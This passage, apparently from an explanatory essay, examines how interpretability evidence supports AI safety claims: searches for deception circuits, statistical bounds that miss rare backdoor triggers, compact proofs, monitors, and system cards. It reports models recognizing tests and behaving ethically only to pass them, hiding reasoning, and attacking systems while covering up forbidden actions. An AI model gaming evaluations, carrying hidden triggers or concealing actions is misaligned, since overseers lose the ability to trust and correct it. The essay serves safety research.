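2. This representation drives its warnings about insecure code.
3. It will do the same in programming languages that nobody has tested.
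4. Nothing in the network makes the assistant insert security holes on purpose.

The first two claims are about a mechanism the researchers have found, so the evidence for them can be good even if most of the network is unexplained. Suppose that changing the direction has the predicted effect on the warnings in 90% of tests, while changing other directions by the same amount has that effect in 2%. The representation clearly affects the warnings. The failures in the other 10% suggest that something else matters too, which would refute only the stronger claim that this representation alone causes every warning. The second claim needs interventions because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a feature can have a clear meaning to people without playing any causal role in what the network does next.

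For the third claim, researchers have to test the explanation on new kinds of input. Failures on these inputs can be hard to notice. For example, developers can change a model's behaviour by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector doesn't raise an error when it stops working on unfamiliar inputs.

The fourth claim is about everything the explanation leaves out. Even with a perfect account of how the assistant detects security holes, we would not know whether another part of the network inserts them. Researchers can search for such a part, but an unsuccessful search may show little. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a team reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations, but the circuit may be in the other 70%.

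We can estimate how much reassurance that search should give. Suppose we initially think there is a 10% chance that a harmful mechanism exists, that it is equally likely to be anywhere, and that the team would certainly recognize it. After the search finds nothing, the chance is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.10 × 0.30) = 7.2%

If the team had covered 90% of the computations, the chance would have fallen to 1.1%. Both figures are optimistic. Nobody can yet measure what share of a model's computations a search has covered, and researchers may fail to recognize a harmful mechanism when they see it. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a team checks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, but features with harmless descriptions also contribute to the deception. The mechanism may also be more likely to lie outside the search, because a capable model could learn to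 encode information in ways that resist known methods.

Searching a replacement model instead of the original adds another gap, because the two can give the same outputs by different means. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend stating exactly what the search covered. For example, a team could report that it found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that none exists.

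### What 300 successful interventions rule out

Researchers who want to support a claim about all of a network's behaviour might test a random sample of interventions. Suppose they run 300 interchange interventions and the high-level model predicts every one correctly. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure might not turn up in 300 tests. If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

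p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The bound applies only to the distribution the researchers sampled. Three hundred interventions on sums of numbers from 1 to 10 do not bound the failure rate for larger numbers. Similarly, tests on ordinary requests to a coding assistant do not bound how often it fails when an attacker chooses the requests.

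Even within the distribution, an average can't reveal a rare trigger. Suppose a network has a million possible inputs and behaves harmfully on one of them. That input is the base, the source or both in about two million of the 10¹² ordered base–source pairs. If the high-level model failed on all of those pairs and no others, its IIA would still be 99.9998%. A random sample of 300 pairs would have a 0.06% chance of including one of them, and researchers would need to sample about 1.5 million pairs for a 95% chance.

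That trigger could still matter a lot. If a service received 100 million requests a day and they resembled the sample, the trigger would appear in about 100 of them. An attacker who knew the trigger could include it in every request. Real triggers can also be much rarer than one in a million, since a trigger could be a password and there are about 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters.

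Looking inside the network may still help, because a monitor that reads the activations on every request doesn't depend on a test sample that happens to contain the trigger. Barez and colleagues cite research in which such a method detected deceptive behaviour that standard output tests had missed. A company that relies on a monitor claims that it would notice a harmful mechanism operating, rather than that none exists. This claim is easier to test, since researchers can plant harmful behaviours in a copy of the model and count how many the monitor catches. They still have to assume that a naturally occurring mechanism would look similar to the planted ones.

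### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Sampling leaves some chance of error, so some researchers have tried to prove how well a network performs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number b. They then prove that for any network of the same design, b is never higher than the true accuracy:

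accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

The simplest such program runs the network on every possible input, which is infeasible for anything large. An explanation of how the network works can make the proof much shorter.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. Each network attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, so most of its attention goes to the largest. It then copies the number it attends to, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

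One of the proofs uses only part of this explanation. To show that a network gets (5, 9, 20, 7) right, it is enough to check simpler inputs in which the 5 and the 9 don't occur together, such as (5, 5, 20, 7) and (9, 9, 20, 7). This works because of how attention averages over the numbers. A shorter proof uses the whole explanation and treats every number well below the largest as if it were the one most likely to cause a mistake.

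| Proof | Calculations needed | Quantities left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 2³⁰ (about 1.1 billion) | 99.92% |
| Partial explanation | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) | 95.31% |
| Whole explanation | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 2¹³ (about 8,000) | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the guarantee gets weaker because the shorter proofs describe the networks less faithfully. A proof has to hold in the worst case, so Gross and colleagues in effect replace the unexplained parts of a network with whatever values would reduce its accuracy most.

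More understanding can therefore improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10, so the total is always 0. If we take the worst case for each part separately, we get 0 and −10, and can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. That total would require y to be 0 and 10 at once. Gross and colleagues used a trick that avoids much of this error when one part depends mainly on the shared variable. Without it, the guarantee in the last row falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, for about the same number of calculations.

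They also compared networks that fitted the explanation to different degrees. Some of the shorter proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number. In networks where this was closer to true, proofs of the same length gave better guarantees. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the guarantee. A proof can therefore serve as a test of faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this method and its follow-up studies from 2024 and 2025 as a way to judge any causal explanation by its accuracy and simplicity.

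The main obstacle is noise with no known structure. Suppose a network has 1,000 unexplained parts, and each shifts a score up or down by 0.01. If the shifts are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. But unless we can prove that they cancel, a guarantee has to allow for a total of 10. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in their tiny networks. They could simplify the attention calculation as a whole with little error. But when they simplified each of its matrices and assumed the worst combination of errors, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. One alternative they mention is to argue about what typically happens instead of proving a strict bound.

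These results are a long way from a safety case. The networks had one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model, and the researchers could shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying only slightly. They could prove a bound on accuracy because "output the largest number" is a precise task. The same approach works for any property that can be formally specified, but nobody has formally specified "doesn't deceive its users". A guarantee of average accuracy can also miss rare triggers, just as a sample can. The 95.31% guarantee allows mistakes on nearly 790,000 inputs, while a one-in-a-million trigger would affect about 17.

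### Confidence bounds that hold whenever testing stops

A less demanding approach is to keep sampling but correct the statistics for how researchers decide when to stop. The bound of 1% after 300 tests assumes that they chose to run 300 tests before seeing any results. In practice, they often check the score as results come in and stop when it seems good enough, which may be during a lucky run. Ordinary 95% intervals then miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

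Asiaee proposes certified interventional fidelity, which solves this problem with intervals that remain valid however often researchers look. Researchers have to supply five things: the network, the explanation, a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The method returns a range for the average score after every test. With 95% confidence, the true average lies within all of these ranges at once:

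Pr(true average is in range n, for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 95%

The simplest version allows a small chance of error at each test, and these chances shrink quickly enough to add up to 5%. After 5,000 tests, its range is the measured average plus or minus 4.6 percentage points, compared with plus or minus 1.9 points when the number of tests is fixed in advance.

A more efficient version works like a series of bets. Suppose a sceptic thinks an explanation fails 10% of the time. We start with 1 dollar and bet against the sceptic on each test, at odds that would be fair if the sceptic were right. With the largest stake the method allows, each success multiplies our money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the sceptic is right, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so we gain nothing on average, and the chance that we ever reach 20 dollars is at most 5%. After 62 successes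 in a row, we have more than 20 dollars and can reject a failure rate of 10%. If we had fixed the number of tests in advance, 29 successes in a row would have been enough, so the option to stop at any time requires 33 extra tests in this case.

Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as they weight the results. If they sample a kind of intervention twice as often as the original distribution would, each result counts half as much. The range still describes the original average, and they find failures sooner. Asiaee found that this didn't help to confirm a score that was already high. In one case, confirming the score took 131 tests instead of 64.

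The first experiments used a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified one of its layers from 512 neurons to 256, 128 or 64, then swapped neurons' values between inputs and checked whether the original and simplified networks still agreed. The best simplified network kept the 256 neurons whose activity varied most. It agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests when each of these neurons had a 10% chance of being swapped. The betting method needed 64 tests to confirm agreement of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141. But when each neuron had a 50% chance of being swapped, the network's agreement fell to 68.9%, and none of the simplified networks could be confirmed at 90%. A certificate based on the 10% swap rate would therefore be badly misleading about agreement at the 50% rate.

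Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small. Each circuit's activations from a normal prompt were copied into a run on a corrupted one, and the score was the share of the normal behaviour that this restored. The betting method confirmed a score of at least 95% after 357 tests for the 13-head circuit, and after 840 tests for a circuit of three name-mover heads. Wang and colleagues needed 26 heads for their circuit and still missed something the network uses, so a set of components can be certified as scoring at least 95% while omitting most of the mechanism.

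The certificate shows that the researchers measured the average accurately but, as Asiaee stresses, not that they measured the right thing. It also holds only if they chose a single explanation before testing. If they test 20 circuits and report the best, a simple correction is to require 99.75% confidence for each. And because the score is an average, the bound can't rule out a one-in-a-million trigger unless the researchers run millions of tests.

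### Evidence in system cards and risk reports

AI companies describe their safety tests in system cards published with new models. The best-known use of interpretability in these tests concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend, had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

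This is evidence for the second kind of claim, that a mechanism drives a behaviour. The researchers didn't need to understand the rest of the model, but they did need to rule out that steering itself causes misbehaviour, for example by subtracting unrelated directions. The result also shows why the 0% couldn't support the fourth kind of claim, because the tests sampled the model's behaviour in situations it recognized as tests, and users' requests come from a different distribution.

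Anthropic used a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences on Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how one copy of a language model is trained to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The descriptions revealed cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. Because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithfulness, a description could be plausible but wrong, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. This seems the right way to use a partly faithful tool, because a false lead then wastes some time but doesn't become a conclusion.

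More recent system cards report how often such states occur. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge rated each one from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The judge gave 43% of transcripts such a rating, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell how much to adjust the other results. One way to estimate the effect would be to suppress the awareness and repeat the tests, as the researchers did with Sonnet 4.5.

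Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are the closest of these documents to safety cases. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that the risk from misalignment is low. One claim is that unknown, severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their alignment. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, such as when a rare trigger is present, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low. Other claims concern whether monitoring and other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned.

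Interpretability has a modest role in this kind of argument. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven reasons to think that a model couldn't undermine the tests of its alignment. The others included the model's unreliability on complex tasks and the results of sabotage evaluations. If the investigations missed something, the argument would be weaker, but the other reasons would still support it.

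Critics think some of the conclusions are still too confident. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, objects that part of the argument treats a lack of evidence for secret misbehaviour as evidence that there is little of it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the AI systems grading the tests come largely from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

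The first objection is right that an unsuccessful search proves little by itself, but it is some evidence that there was nothing to find if the search would probably have found it. Experiments with planted misbehaviour matter because they test how well a search finds what is there. Anthropic has also revised its conclusions in response to new evidence. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

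### Whether explanations should aim to be complete

Many researchers once hoped that interpretability would support the fourth kind of claim directly. If they could explain everything in a network, they could check that none of it was harmful. Two leading groups have since moved away from that aim.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks. It now gives more weight to research that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported a similar decline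 in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why. Monitoring for misalignment and finding the causes of behaviour both depend mainly on showing that a mechanism is present and drives a behaviour.

Nanda and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. They argue that researchers should judge their methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on which success would be real evidence of progress towards a safety goal. Their main example is their own research on sparse autoencoders, which occupied them for much of 2024. They improved on measures such as reconstruction error, but they couldn't tell what reducing the error without eliminating it showed about the method's usefulness. They learned more from testing specific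 predictions, such as that classifiers built on a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs, which mostly turned out to be false.

Barez and colleagues say that complete understanding of neural networks still seems far out of reach, though they don't claim that attempts at it are useless or should stop. They add that waiting for complete understanding before releasing any system would delay the benefits and lessons of real use. They think partial understanding combined with strong tests and safeguards may be enough for general AI services, except in high-stakes uses.

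Some critics think this gives up too much. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post argues that the most important scientific advances come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small steps. Science has advanced in both ways, so its history doesn't settle how a safety team should spend the next year.

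A more specific criticism concerns the proxy tasks themselves. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less informative once people try to improve it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more hostile, objecting that a model used to put activations into words can invent the thoughts it is supposed to reveal. Researchers can reduce both problems by keeping some tasks out of development and checking descriptions with interventions, as they would for any alignment map.

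Completeness is also an imperfect target. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers explained small networks trained to compose elements of a mathematical group. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third team showed that both were incomplete. If careful researchers can wrongly think they have fully explained a small network, a claim to have fully explained a language model would need very strong evidence.

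Usefulness is therefore a reasonable standard for most of what companies now want from interpretability. A tool that reliably detects evaluation awareness is valuable even if it leaves most of the model unexplained. But its success on any number of proxy tasks doesn't show that the unexplained part is harmless. Until researchers can explain far more of a network, a company that wants to claim that its model won't cause a catastrophe also needs other evidence, such as limits on what the model can access, monitors that have caught planted misbehaviour, and people who can stop the model when a monitor raises an alarm.
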